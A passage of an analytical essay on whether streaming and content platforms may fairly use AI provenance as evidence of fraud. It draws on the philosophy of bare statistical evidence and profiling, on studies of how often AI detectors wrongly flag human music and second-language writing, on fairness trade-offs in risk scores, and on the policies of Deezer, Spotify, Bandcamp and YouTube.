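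But a judgement can pass these tests and still be unfair. Beeghly imagines a bigot on a bus who sees a crowd of gay rights protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He can't get off to learn more about them, and he believes they chose to act as they do, so his judgement passes both tests, but it still wrongs them. Munch and Knudsen also object that we can violate someone's autonomy without ignoring their individuality, for example by locking them up.

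Munch and Knudsen think we should pay attention to what people do as agents, whether alone or as part of a group that acts together. This distinction is useful for fraud teams. If accounts share a payment address and play each other's songs at the same hours, they may well be acting together, and evidence of that is evidence about what somebody did. But people who use the same music generator mostly have no connection to each other.

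### The gatecrasher

The musician's complaint also resembles an old puzzle about evidence in court. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet most people think the spectator should win. Many still think so if 990 of the 1,000 sneaked in, so the closeness of 50.1% to even can't fully explain their view.

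A service that withheld royalties from every AI stream because 85% of such streams were fraudulent would be relying on what philosophers call bare statistical evidence.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with the right causal connection to what the defendant did. If a guard testifies that she saw him climb the fence, his climb caused her testimony. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection to what he did.

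In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing instead whether the evidence would probably have been different if the man had paid. The guard probably wouldn't have accused him, but the attendance figures would have looked much the same. They call evidence that passes this test sensitive, and they defend the test by appealing to incentives. If someone can lose a lawsuit for being at a rodeo where many people didn't pay, buying a ticket does little to protect him.

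Listening data passes both tests for streaming fraud, since bots cause the suspicious pattern and it would probably be absent without them. AI provenance usually fails, because the musician's string part would be AI-generated whether or not she used bots. A fraudster like Michael Smith is a harder case, because he bought AI songs to spread out his bots' plays. But a platform can't tell from an AI flag whether an uploader is more like Smith or the musician.

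The point about incentives also applies to platforms. If a service penalises people for using AI whether or not they commit fraud, they gain nothing by being honest.

The main objection is that all evidence rests on statistics. We trust the guard because people in her position are usually right. A court that accepted witnesses who were right 80% of the time, but rejected statistics that were right 95% of the time, would decide more cases wrongly. Enoch and colleagues can reply that accuracy isn't the only aim, because a court's rules also influence how people behave. This reply works for a platform only if uploaders have some idea of how the platform makes its decisions.

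A high score from a misuse classifier isn't necessarily bare statistical evidence. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) argues that probabilities from software can sometimes meet a court's standard of proof. Whether a fraud score could do so presumably depends on the information used to calculate it.

A platform that uses AI origin as only one signal among many may still face the objection that it should not use it at all. Pundik observes in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* that criminal courts exclude base rates with few exceptions. One of his examples is a prosecutor who cites the high rate of gun crime in a neighbourhood as evidence against a resident. People object that the rate is too weak to convict the resident by itself, but they also find it inappropriate to use it at all. A platform is not a criminal court, but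 a musician who loses her income because an AI flag raised her score could make the same objection.

### A trait that people choose

The fourth premise is that AI use is a fair basis for suspicion because people choose it. Jorgensen gives the clearest account of why this might matter. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. On this view, one person's wrongdoing doesn't weaken another's claim against extra costs, even if they belong to the same group. The criminal justice system may still use a trait to predict crime, under three conditions:

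- people must be able to control whether they have the trait
- the authorities must be open about using it
- any extra burdens that people can't avoid must bring larger benefits to those same people

AI use meets the first condition much better than race does. A musician who doesn't want extra checks can hire a violinist instead of generating the strings, or leave them out. Risse and Zeckhauser say people particularly resent profiling when it targets part of their identity, and few people consider using a music generator part of theirs.

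But being able to avoid a burden doesn't make it fair. If a platform found more fraud among people who upload on Sundays, honest musicians could easily wait until Monday, but the platform would still owe them a reason for making them wait. Using AI is not a step towards fraud in the way that renting a thousand bots is. Jorgensen also cites the lawyer Barbara Underwood's warning against using behaviour that people generally regard as private, even if they control it. That might include how someone composes at home.

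People can also come under suspicion without really choosing to use AI. If a detector wrongly flags a guitarist's own playing as AI-generated, the guitarist can't avoid that by giving up AI. And as phones and editing software apply AI by default, more people will produce content with AI provenance without having made much of a choice.

Jorgensen's second condition is a problem for platforms, which rarely say how they weigh AI provenance because fraudsters could use that information to evade detection. Jorgensen points out that such evasion is a problem only if the trait is weakly linked to wrongdoing, people can change it, changing it is easy, and the change doesn't make them any less guilty. A college that selects students by a reasoning test doesn't mind if they practise reasoning to pass it, but a fraudster who deletes an AI label is just as guilty as before. AI provenance meets all four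 of these criteria, so it is the kind of evidence that platforms have most reason to keep secret. But secrecy prevents honest people from choosing to avoid suspicion, and that choice was supposed to make the suspicion fair.

Jorgensen thinks the criminal law should almost never use secret predictors, but she is less strict about other administrative decisions. She considers financial fraud the most promising use of prediction because one offence can have many victims, and because the people who face extra scrutiny tend to be well off, so it is "little more than a hassle" for them. Streaming fraud can also have many victims. Smith took money from everyone who shared the royalty pool. But many people who make music with AI are hobbyists or struggling professionals, and a delayed payment could matter a great deal to them.

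### When AI use stands in for disability or language

Some people can't easily give up AI. A composer who has lost the use of her hands may need it to turn a hummed melody into a piano part. A shopkeeper who writes English as a second language may need it to describe his stock without mistakes. People don't choose their disabilities or their first language, and many countries ban disability discrimination. A classifier that penalises AI use puts these people at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to.

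If some people can avoid suspicion by giving up AI, those who can't will make up a growing share of the people it burdens. Suppose that 1,000 honest people on a platform use AI, and 100 of them, or 10%, rely on it because of a disability. If 800 of the others stop using AI to avoid the checks, only 200 honest people remain under suspicion, and half of them are disabled. The platform could report an 80% fall in the number of honest people it burdens. Jorgensen warns about reforms with this result, because it is much harder to find the political will to help when only marginalised people bear the remaining burden.

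The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that we have a duty not to compound injustice, which we do when we treat the effects of a wrong someone has suffered as a reason to disadvantage them again. For example, some American insurers used to charge women more or refuse them cover if their partners had beaten them, because these women were more likely to need medical care. The prediction was accurate, but by acting on it the insurers disadvantaged women for having been abused. Risk scores in criminal justice can have the same fault. Dancy (2026) notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that having experienced parental neglect or domestic violence can raise an offender's score.

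The shopkeeper might have started using AI because customers assumed that sellers with imperfect English were dishonest. If a platform then treated his AI-written listings as a sign of fraud, it would compound that injustice. The composer's case is less clear. If she lost the use of her hands through illness, nobody wronged her by making her ill. But if she needs AI because music software has never been accessible to her, she may have suffered an injustice, and the platform would add to it.

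Critics can object that almost every disadvantage has some injustice in its history, so Hellman's duty could rule out most predictions. The duty is more plausible as one strong reason among others, which a platform could outweigh by showing that the suspicion prevents serious harm. It also doesn't cover disadvantages that nobody caused unjustly. Jorgensen's conditions protect people more in those cases, because they depend on whether people can really avoid the burden and whether they gain from it, regardless of how they came to need AI.

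So the fourth premise is at best true of some users. It holds for a hobbyist who could easily work without AI, but a platform that has only an "AI-generated" flag can't distinguish the hobbyist from the composer.

### Should harm matter instead of origin?

A more direct objection is that social media platforms should decide what to remove by how harmful it is, not by the technology that produced it, as Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue in *Moderating Synthetic Content*. They oppose both a general ban on AI-generated content and special rules for it. A ban would be hard to enforce and would also remove a great deal of content that people have good reasons to make and see.

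In their main argument, Fisher and colleagues compare two identical posts claiming that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. One person made up the first, and another copied the second from a chatbot. If readers don't know where the posts came from, they argue, both are equally likely to mislead, so a platform has no reason to remove only the second. They therefore criticise the policies of X and TikTok, and an older Meta policy, for treating AI content more harshly. They think moderation rules should be "blind to creation technologies".

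They allow some real or apparent exceptions. A fake recording of a politician may be harmless satire if it is labelled as AI-generated, so provenance can change how much harm content does. They also approve of labelling AI content, because audiences have an interest in knowing its source. In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher (2024) argues that platforms should enforce a duty to label it.

Their argument doesn't directly rule out using provenance as evidence. The two posts about eating rocks are equally harmful because everything that could mislead a reader is in the words. With streaming fraud, however, bots may be playing one of two identical songs and not the other, and nobody can hear the difference. A platform needs evidence from outside the song, and how someone made it could be part of that evidence. A rule against bots can apply equally to everyone even if the platform looks for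 bots in some places more than others, just as a speed limit applies on every road although police watch some roads more closely.

Fisher and colleagues say that platforms should write their rules neutrally and apply them consistently. If consistency means that equally honest people should face an equal risk of a mistaken penalty, then treating content as more suspicious because AI generated it is inconsistent. But that interpretation of consistency is a further moral claim about enforcement, and comparing identical posts doesn't establish it. Fisher and colleagues also accept that moderation at very large scale may justifiably remove some legitimate speech, though they still find the loss regrettable.

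Another part of their argument is a bigger problem for platforms that penalise AI use. They argue that a platform that respects free expression should target only wrongful harm, so it must be able to explain why the person had a duty not to post the content. An honest musician who uses AI has broken no such duty, so the platform can't justify removing her song on that basis. They also suspect that recommendations should be neutral about technology, though they don't argue for this at length. Deezer excludes all AI tracks from recommendations, which conflicts with that suggestion unless its listeners' preference for human music is reason enough.

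### A review or a penalty?

Hardly anyone would have objected if the organisers of the rodeo had asked the man to show his ticket, because a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay is a good reason to ask, even if it is too weak to justify making him pay.

The arguments about bare statistical evidence are therefore mostly objections to penalties. A review looks for the evidence that an AI flag lacks, and what it finds depends on what the uploader has done. The demand for resilient confidence is also mostly an objection to penalties, since a review can show whether new information would change the estimate. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work and also objects specifically to punishment, arguing that punishing people because of a prediction is incompatible with their right to be treated as individuals.

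Other arguments also apply to reviews. Risse and Zeckhauser's dispute with Lever is about police stops and searches, which are closer to reviews than to punishments. Jorgensen counts extra scrutiny as a burden that people should have a fair chance to avoid. And a platform that makes the composer who can't use her hands prove her honesty every few months may be compounding an injustice, even if it always clears her.

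Frequent reviews can also become something like a penalty. In the earlier example of checking AI content first, AI uploaders had a 30% chance of being reviewed, compared with 5% for other uploaders. If the platform repeated this every year with a new random selection, an honest AI user would have an 83% chance of at least one review within five years, compared with 23% for other honest uploaders. That might be acceptable if a review took five minutes and delayed nothing, but it would be much harder to defend if each review froze the musician's payments for a month.

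If a platform adds points to an account's fraud score because its content is AI-generated, those points can push the account over the threshold for an automatic ban. The AI flag then becomes a reason for punishment rather than just a reason for review. To prevent this, the platform could require that the evidence for any penalty be sufficient without the AI flag.

Risse and Zeckhauser also suggest making unequal checks fairer by compensating everyone whom the police screen but don't arrest. This spreads the cost of security across all the people who benefit from it. Platforms could do this more easily than police forces, because they already pay their uploaders. Paying $20 to each of the 462 honest people reviewed in the earlier example would cost $9,240, plus interest on any royalties the platform had held back. The payments would also give the platform a financial reason to stop the extra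 checks on AI uploaders if those checks weren't finding enough fraud.

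## Which legitimate creators are wrongly penalised?

Two groups of honest creators are wrongly penalised. Some make their work without AI, but a detector flags it as AI-generated. Others do use AI, so the detector is right about their work, but the platform is wrong to treat them as likely fraudsters. A more accurate detector would protect creators who don't use AI, but it wouldn't help honest creators who do, and might flag more of them. To compensate honest creators for unequal checks, a platform would first have to identify them.

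### Writers whom detectors mistake for AI

The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, but only 5.1% of the American students' essays (recounted in Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, *Different Time, Different Language*, 2026). All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 or so essays by Chinese students.

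Liang's team blamed perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so a detector may take low perplexity as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words, because they know fewer rare ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of this explanation. Detectors flagged far more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. They flagged far fewer of the second-language essays after ChatGPT made the word choices more like a native speaker's, so a student who wrote without AI could have avoided a false flag by having ChatGPT revise the essay.

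Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the second-language essays and none of the American ones. The error rate for second-language essays is much lower than in 2023, but the gap between the groups is still large. Perplexity had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores, so something else must explain the gap. The groups also differed in more than language, since the second-language writers were taking an English exam and the Americans were in eighth grade.

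The gap disappeared in Czech, where Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The non-native speakers' essays had higher perplexity than the native speakers', probably because Czech grammar is complicated and their mistakes made the text harder to predict. A detector that the researchers trained themselves also showed no statistically significant difference between native and non-native speakers, but it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the essays by older native students and three quarters of those by advanced non-native speakers.

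*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids comparing different groups of people by using 135,389 documents, mostly academic, that non-native speakers wrote in English and native speakers then edited. AI can't have contributed much to the documents from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers counted any AI flag on those as a false positive. They tested 13 detectors, five of which are in the table.

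| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged as AI-generated | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A competent platform would notice if its detector flagged every document. Error rates like those of Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE are more worrying because they are easier to miss. The same human editing made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely, so a writer who pays for an editor can't know whether the editing will help. The study shows that second-language writers' risk of being wrongly flagged depends greatly on which detector a platform chooses. It has no originals by native speakers, so it doesn't show whether second-language writers are wrongly flagged more often than native speakers.

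Editors already use such detectors to screen submissions, and *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on writers who say editors falsely accused them. A shopkeeper whose listings went through a similar detector could have the same problem. Young and colleagues gave an accuracy of roughly 95% for in-house image and video detectors, but that figure combines missed AI content with wrongly flagged human work, so we can't tell from it how many photographers a detector would wrongly flag.

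### How often do detectors mistake human music for AI?

Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page for its detector, gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, roughly as many as AI-generated ones. At 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag 9 human-made tracks a day, or about 3,300 a year, and at 1% it would flag 900 a day, or almost 330,000 a year.

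A platform that wrongly flags 1% of human-made tracks could still truthfully say that about 99% of its AI flags were correct. At that false-positive rate, *IncrementDET* detects 90.8% of the tracks from the twelve generators it covers. Given 90,000 AI tracks from those generators and 90,000 human ones, it would correctly flag about 81,700 and wrongly flag 900. Its developers advise platforms to calibrate it on their own catalogue and to find further evidence before acting against a musician.

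Independent tests have found much higher error rates than Deezer advertises, though not for Deezer's live system. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) trained nine published detection methods on a large collection of human and AI music. On new tracks from the same collection, five were at least 99.5% accurate, averaged over human and AI music. The researchers then tried the detectors on 8,672 human-made tracks from another archive, all uploaded before 2010. The best of those five wrongly flagged 20% as AI-generated, and the other four flagged more than 40%.

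A method published by Deezer's researchers did best on the older tracks, wrongly flagging 5.6% of them. At that rate, a service would mislabel about 5,000 human-made tracks a day. Liu and colleagues suspect that even this result was partly due to a tendency to call music human, because the method also missed many tracks from AI generators it had not encountered in training. Deezer's own system has different training data and may well do better, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked the 0.01% figure. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), Deezer's researchers reached 99.8% accuracy in tests but warned that a deployed detector might do worse, for example on altered audio or on music from new generators.

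Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial products. Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human-made tracks. Ircam Amplify, whose customers include distributors and streaming services, wrongly flagged about 2%, judging by its published results. An earlier study, *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), found that Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 7 of 150 human-made tracks (4.7%). With so few tracks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, so the two results are compatible.

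### Which musicians do detectors get wrong?

Electronic musicians seem particularly at risk. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays reports that detectors have wrongly flagged darkwave, post-punk and synthesizer music from the 1980s. Detectors may mistake the artificial sound of drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals for generative AI.

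*当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026) describes a German musician, André Grafert, who released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man. He says he used no generative AI, but a detector called SubmitHub flagged all 23 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A publicity company then tested the band's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when using audio from YouTube but cleared the same seven when using audio from Spotify, and it blamed the poor quality of YouTube's files. Only Grafert's own account supports his claim about the covers, but the seven flags on the band's recordings were wrong, because the recordings predate modern music generators.

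The same article reports that QQ Music, a Chinese streaming service, put AI labels on songs by a producer who works with Vocaloid, a singing synthesizer. One of the songs dates from 2016. For some of the songs, the service wanted more proof even after the producer had supplied the separate recorded tracks.

Singers in less common languages and styles could also be wrongly flagged. *Melody or Machine* (2025), whose training data is 82% English, warns that detectors may be unfair to genres and vocal styles that are rare in the training data. The worry is reasonable, but neither this warning nor the individual cases measure how much the error rate differs between genres.

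In 2026, TuneCore refused to distribute *So Many Roads*, an album by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, because its reviewers had found signs of AI in one track, "Who Can Be Against Me". Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) quotes TuneCore's letter, in which the company objects to AI tools trained on improperly licensed data. Michigan appealed, asked for a human reviewer, and posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. He eventually removed the song so that he could release the rest of the album in August. The article does not report the outcome of the appeal.

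Under TuneCore's rules, the suspected use of unlicensed AI tools was enough to block the album, and TuneCore did not accuse Michigan of fraud. If a platform instead adds points to a fraud score for AI origin, most false AI flags will not lead to a fraud flag, because most accounts are well below the threshold. Suppose that 2% of the 900 human-made tracks wrongly flagged as AI each day come from accounts close enough for the extra points to push them over the threshold. The platform would then wrongly flag 18 tracks a day for fraud.

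Evon Mullings, general manager of the Jamaica Music Society, told the newspaper that such mistakes are becoming more common as streaming services press distributors to identify AI music before it reaches them. He advises producers to check whether every drum hit falls exactly on the beat and whether they have used heavy Auto-Tune, since a detector may treat either as a sign of AI. If he is right, musicians may start changing their sound to avoid being flagged.

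### Did AI detection cause the DistroKid removals?

In autumn 2026, independent musicians began reporting that songs they had released through DistroKid had disappeared from streaming services. DistroKid delivers perhaps 30–40% of all new music, so even a small change in its policies can affect many people. Universal Music Group, the largest record company, had sued it in September.

Universal accuses DistroKid of flooding services with undisclosed AI "slop" and of distributing sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal's recordings. The lawsuit lists 1,000 recordings, and Universal says the case is not about clearly labelled AI music (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). On 4 December, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case and called the claim that it lacks adequate filters "flat-out wrong".

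Some commentators blamed the removals on AI detectors. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, argues that the industry is deleting real artists because its software can't identify who is human. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, more cautiously infers that DistroKid has tightened its automated enforcement. But DistroKid, which Houghton quotes, said it removed "a very small number of recordings" in response to Universal's claims.

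The individual cases mostly fit that explanation. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) describes Josh Sahunta, a Nashville singer-songwriter whose 2022 album disappeared and whose royalties DistroKid froze. Customer support cited copyright infringement but didn't tell him whose copyright. Another musician, McGwire, lost six songs, one of them for supposedly sampling a song that came out two years after his own. Others lost licensed covers and out-of-copyright recordings from a century ago. A system that compares songs with existing recordings could easily make these mistakes, but there is no particular reason an AI detector would flag covers more than other songs.

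So copyright claims are the better-supported explanation for the known removals, though AI detection may have contributed to some. A separate case against the music generator Suno may provide evidence of this. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony want DistroKid to disclose how many AI songs it distributes, and Boles mentions a dispute over its AI-detection records. If those records cover the removed songs, they could show whether a detector had flagged them.

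### Honest people who do use AI

Honest AI users probably outnumber the musicians whose work detectors mistake for AI. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day. Even if 90% of them were fraudulent, which nobody has shown, the remaining 9,000 would be ten times the roughly 900 human-made tracks that a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag each day. A penalty based on AI origin alone would fall on all 9,000, even if the detector made no mistakes.

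Some of these penalties directly reduce people's audience or income. Deezer excludes AI tracks from editorial playlists and recommendations, which Deezer (2026) says ensures that "real artists continue to be promoted". 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports that Tidal pays no royalties on recordings it judges to be entirely AI-generated, so an honest uploader of such recordings earns nothing there even from genuine listeners. Some AI music has an audience to lose. DW notes that a song by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-generated act, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart.

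Two of Deezer's rules can also combine to hurt hobbyists. The company leaves AI tracks out of recommendations, which makes them more likely to go unstreamed, and it removes AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. An amateur with a handful of listeners could therefore lose a song without breaking any rule. They would lose little money, since an unplayed song earns nothing, but listeners could no longer find the song on Deezer.

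For musicians who use AI for only part of a song, the penalty may depend on which detector a platform uses. Liu and colleagues had AI remix human compositions, then measured how often each detector missed the AI's involvement. One detector missed none of these tracks, while Ircam Amplify missed 40%. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) tries to identify which parts of a song AI made, but reports that its system still produces many false positives. It calls for artists to have some recourse, especially if a mistake could cost them money.

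An accurate AI label can still mislead people about how much of a work AI made. In September 2026, a Chinese music service automatically labelled a new song by the singer Huang Tingting as AI-assisted, and some listeners began to doubt that it was her work. Her studio said that people had written and sung the song, and that AI had only helped process the audio at the end. Listeners couldn't tell from the label whether AI had only helped process the audio or had composed most of the song.

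Fraudsters may find it easier than honest users to avoid these penalties. When Liu and colleagues changed the pitch or timing of AI tracks, Deezer's published method missed 94% of them. Fraudsters have a good reason to make such changes, and how the result sounds doesn't matter when bots are playing the tracks. Honest musicians have listeners who care about the sound, and may not know that a detector is involved. A penalty for AI origin could therefore fall mostly on honest users.

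"Faceless" YouTube channels, whose creators narrate without appearing on camera, have a related problem. YouTube withholds advertising income from content it considers inauthentic, such as generic, repetitive videos. Scott, in *The moment half your uploads are made by nobody*, relays a Hollywood Reporter interview in which Doctor NOS, an educational YouTuber with 1.8 million subscribers, said creators like him were losing this income. Some have hired on-camera hosts to look human. This account is second-hand, and although the channels it describes have human writers and editors, it doesn't establish whether they use AI. It is stronger evidence that honest creators can lose income by resembling mass producers of AI videos than evidence that YouTube penalises honest AI use.

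### Who depends on AI tools?

Some legitimate creators can't easily give up AI, such as the country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his ability to speak and sing after a stroke in 2013. For a new song he released in 2024, his producer used AI to turn another singer's performance into Travis's voice. A detector would be right to flag the vocals as AI-generated, and a rule could rightly require a label. But raising a fraud score because of that flag would penalise Travis for using the technology that let him release new music.

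A streaming service that wrongly penalised Travis would probably correct the mistake quickly because he is famous. The account of a lesser-known singer with the same disability might look like any other new account with synthetic vocals. Deezer's fraud figures don't cover disability or first language, so we can't tell from them how many people are in this position.

Second-language writers can be wrongly penalised whether or not they use AI. Some detectors will flag their English as AI-generated even when they write without AI. If they use AI to correct their English, a detector may flag the text correctly, and a platform that associates AI with fraud may treat them with suspicion. The 2023 experiment suggests that AI editing could sometimes help them avoid detection, but that only helps writers who are willing to hide the editing. A rule requiring them to disclose it would expose them to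 the same suspicion.

### What we don't know about mistakes and appeals

Nobody has published a count of the people affected by either kind of mistake. DistroKid calls its removals very small in number, but its catalogue has more than 20 million tracks, so even 0.01% would be 2,000. News reports also give a skewed picture, because they mostly cover people who can attract attention. For example, TuneCore questioned new recordings by the metalcore band Zao in April 2026, after distributing the band's music for more than ten years. Zao published its recording files but couldn't reach anyone at the company who could explain the decision. TuneCore resolved the problem only after the band complained publicly.

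People who admit to using AI probably get less sympathy than a band like Zao, so we should expect to hear about fewer of their cases even if many are wrongly penalised.

We know almost nothing about how often appeals succeed. Zao got its release back, Papa Michigan gave up his song, and the music journalist Christopher Wieduwilt describes an artist whose distributor rejected several appeals. These three cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even a complete list of appeals would miss creators who never learned that a platform had reduced their reach, or who decided that a few dollars in royalties weren't worth an appeal.

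The usual evidence for an appeal also helps only musicians who didn't use AI. Mullings says that musicians can send videos of themselves at work, screenshots of their recording software or the separate tracks that make up a song. This could show that a person made the music, but not that an honest AI user's listeners are real, which is what that user would need to show if suspected of fraud. The streaming service holds the listening data, so the musician has to rely on someone there to check it.

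A streaming service could fairly easily measure how often its detector mistakes human music for AI-generated music. It has millions of songs from before modern music generators existed, so it could run the detector on them and publish the share it flags, broken down by genre and language. This wouldn't cover newer styles of human music, but it would give outsiders figures they could compare, instead of a single advertised one. Measuring how often the service wrongly penalises honest AI users is much harder, because it would have to establish which users are honest.

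### Why equal accuracy can mean unequal mistakes

Suppose a platform solved all these problems. It knows exactly who uses AI, and its misuse classifier works equally well for AI users and everyone else. In each group, 80% of its fraud flags are correct and it misses 30% of the fraudsters. If AI users commit fraud more often, honest AI users will still be more likely than other honest users to be falsely flagged for fraud.

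In this invented example, each group has 20,000 members. The fraud rate is 20% among AI users and 5% among the others.

| | AI users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 2,800 | 700 |
| Honest people flagged for fraud | 700 | 175 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 4.4% | 0.9% |

An honest AI user is almost five times as likely as another honest person to be wrongly flagged for fraud. The platform wrongly flags one honest person for every four fraudsters it catches, and it catches more fraudsters among AI users, so it also makes more mistakes in that group. Those mistakes are spread over fewer honest people, because there are 16,000 honest AI users and 19,000 honest people who don't use AI.

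Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which examined risk scores for criminal defendants. If *p* is a group's fraud rate, *c* is the share of flags that are correct and *m* is the share of fraudsters that the classifier misses, then:

share of honest people flagged = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *c*) ÷ *c*) × (1 − *m*)

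If *c* and *m* are the same for both groups, the result depends only on *p*. So a platform can't equalise all three measures while the fraud rates differ, unless its classifier makes no false flags or catches no fraud.

The platform could instead give honest people in both groups an equal risk of being wrongly flagged. Suppose it ignores AI origin and relies on behaviour, such as listening patterns, which reveals fraud equally well in both groups. It flags 70% of fraudsters and 0.9% of honest people in each. Nothing changes for other users. Among AI users, it wrongly flags about 147 honest people instead of 700, and 95% of the flags are correct. It catches as many fraudsters as before because this classifier uses better evidence about AI users than the one in the table.

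If the platform then added points for AI origin, it would catch more than 70% of the fraudsters among AI users, but it would also flag more honest AI users. Some people would call that fair because the platform could then apply the same minimum probability of fraud to AI users and everyone else. Others would call it unfair because honest AI users would be more likely than other honest people to be flagged. Whether that unequal burden is wrong is a moral question.

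Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a platform gives everyone a probability of fraud, and we want three things:

- the probabilities are accurate in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% are fraudsters
- honest people have the same average score in both groups
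- fraudsters have the same average score in both groups

Call the average score of honest people *x* and that of fraudsters *y*. If the probabilities are accurate, the average score in each group must equal its fraud rate:

- AI users: 0.20 × *y* + 0.80 × *x* = 0.20
- other users: 0.05 × *y* + 0.95 × *x* = 0.05

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the platform identifies every fraudster with certainty and never suspects an honest person. Any real classifier has to give up at least one of the three conditions, unless the two groups have the same fraud rate. The conflict between the conditions is smaller when the fraud rates are closer together or the evidence about individuals is better. We don't know how large the conflict is for AI music, because no service has published the fraud rate among uploaders.

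A detector can also put people in the wrong group. If the platform in the table wrongly classed a guitarist as an AI user, it would judge her by that group's standard. Her chance of being falsely flagged for fraud could rise from about 0.9% to about 4.4%.

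## How else could a platform act on the correlation?

A wrong AI flag puts the guitarist at risk of a fraud flag only because the platform counts AI origin in her fraud score. Deezer, Spotify, Bandcamp, YouTube and arXiv have all published rules that respond to the correlation between AI content and fraud in other ways, although companies rarely reveal everything that goes into their scores.

### What five platforms do

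Deezer considers whether a track is AI-generated when deciding what to promote, but pays for streams according to whether they were manipulated. The promotion rule is still intended to reduce what AI tracks earn, since Wendel describes keeping them out of recommendations as a first step towards stopping them from diluting the royalty pool. Deezer has also announced a switch, due by the end of 2026, that will let users remove AI music from search results. Using the switch isn't an accusation of fraud, but if many people use it, genuine streams of AI music will fall while bots keep playing it, so the share of AI streams that are fraudulent will rise.

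The rules Spotify announced in 2025 mostly target conduct. Spotify allows a cloned voice only if the singer has authorised it. Artists can also report music that someone else has delivered to their profile, even before its release, whether or not it was made with AI. Spotify promised not to down-rank tracks because an artist disclosed AI use, and to treat all music equally regardless of the tools used to make it. Leaving AI Personas out of recommendations doesn't strictly break that promise, because the persona badge describes how an artist is presented to the public and not the tools they use, but this distinction may not reassure musicians who are deciding whether to disclose their AI use.

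Bandcamp, a store where fans buy music from artists, banned AI music on 13 January 2026, according to Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy*. MusicRadar reports that the ban covers music generated wholly or in "substantial part" by AI. According to Blunt Magazine, Bandcamp also reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", which is a low standard of proof for taking down someone's album.

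Bandcamp asks listeners to report AI music and has staff review the reports. The law firm CMS doubts that this will work well, because 97% of people in a recent study couldn't tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated. (The figure appears to come from a Deezer survey in which people heard only two AI songs and one human one.)

YouTube's current rules don't let creators earn money from generic or repetitive videos. These include templated AI videos, but also templated slideshows and storylines that a person could have made by hand. Creators can still earn money if they use AI to edit a script or draw a character they invented. One rule does depend on the use of AI, and it stops a channel from earning money if an AI persona poses as a human expert and gives advice on topics such as health, law or finance.

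These rules took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Tubefilter (2026) describes them as a clearer statement of existing policy, but the policy YouTube had online in June contained no separate rule about AI personas.

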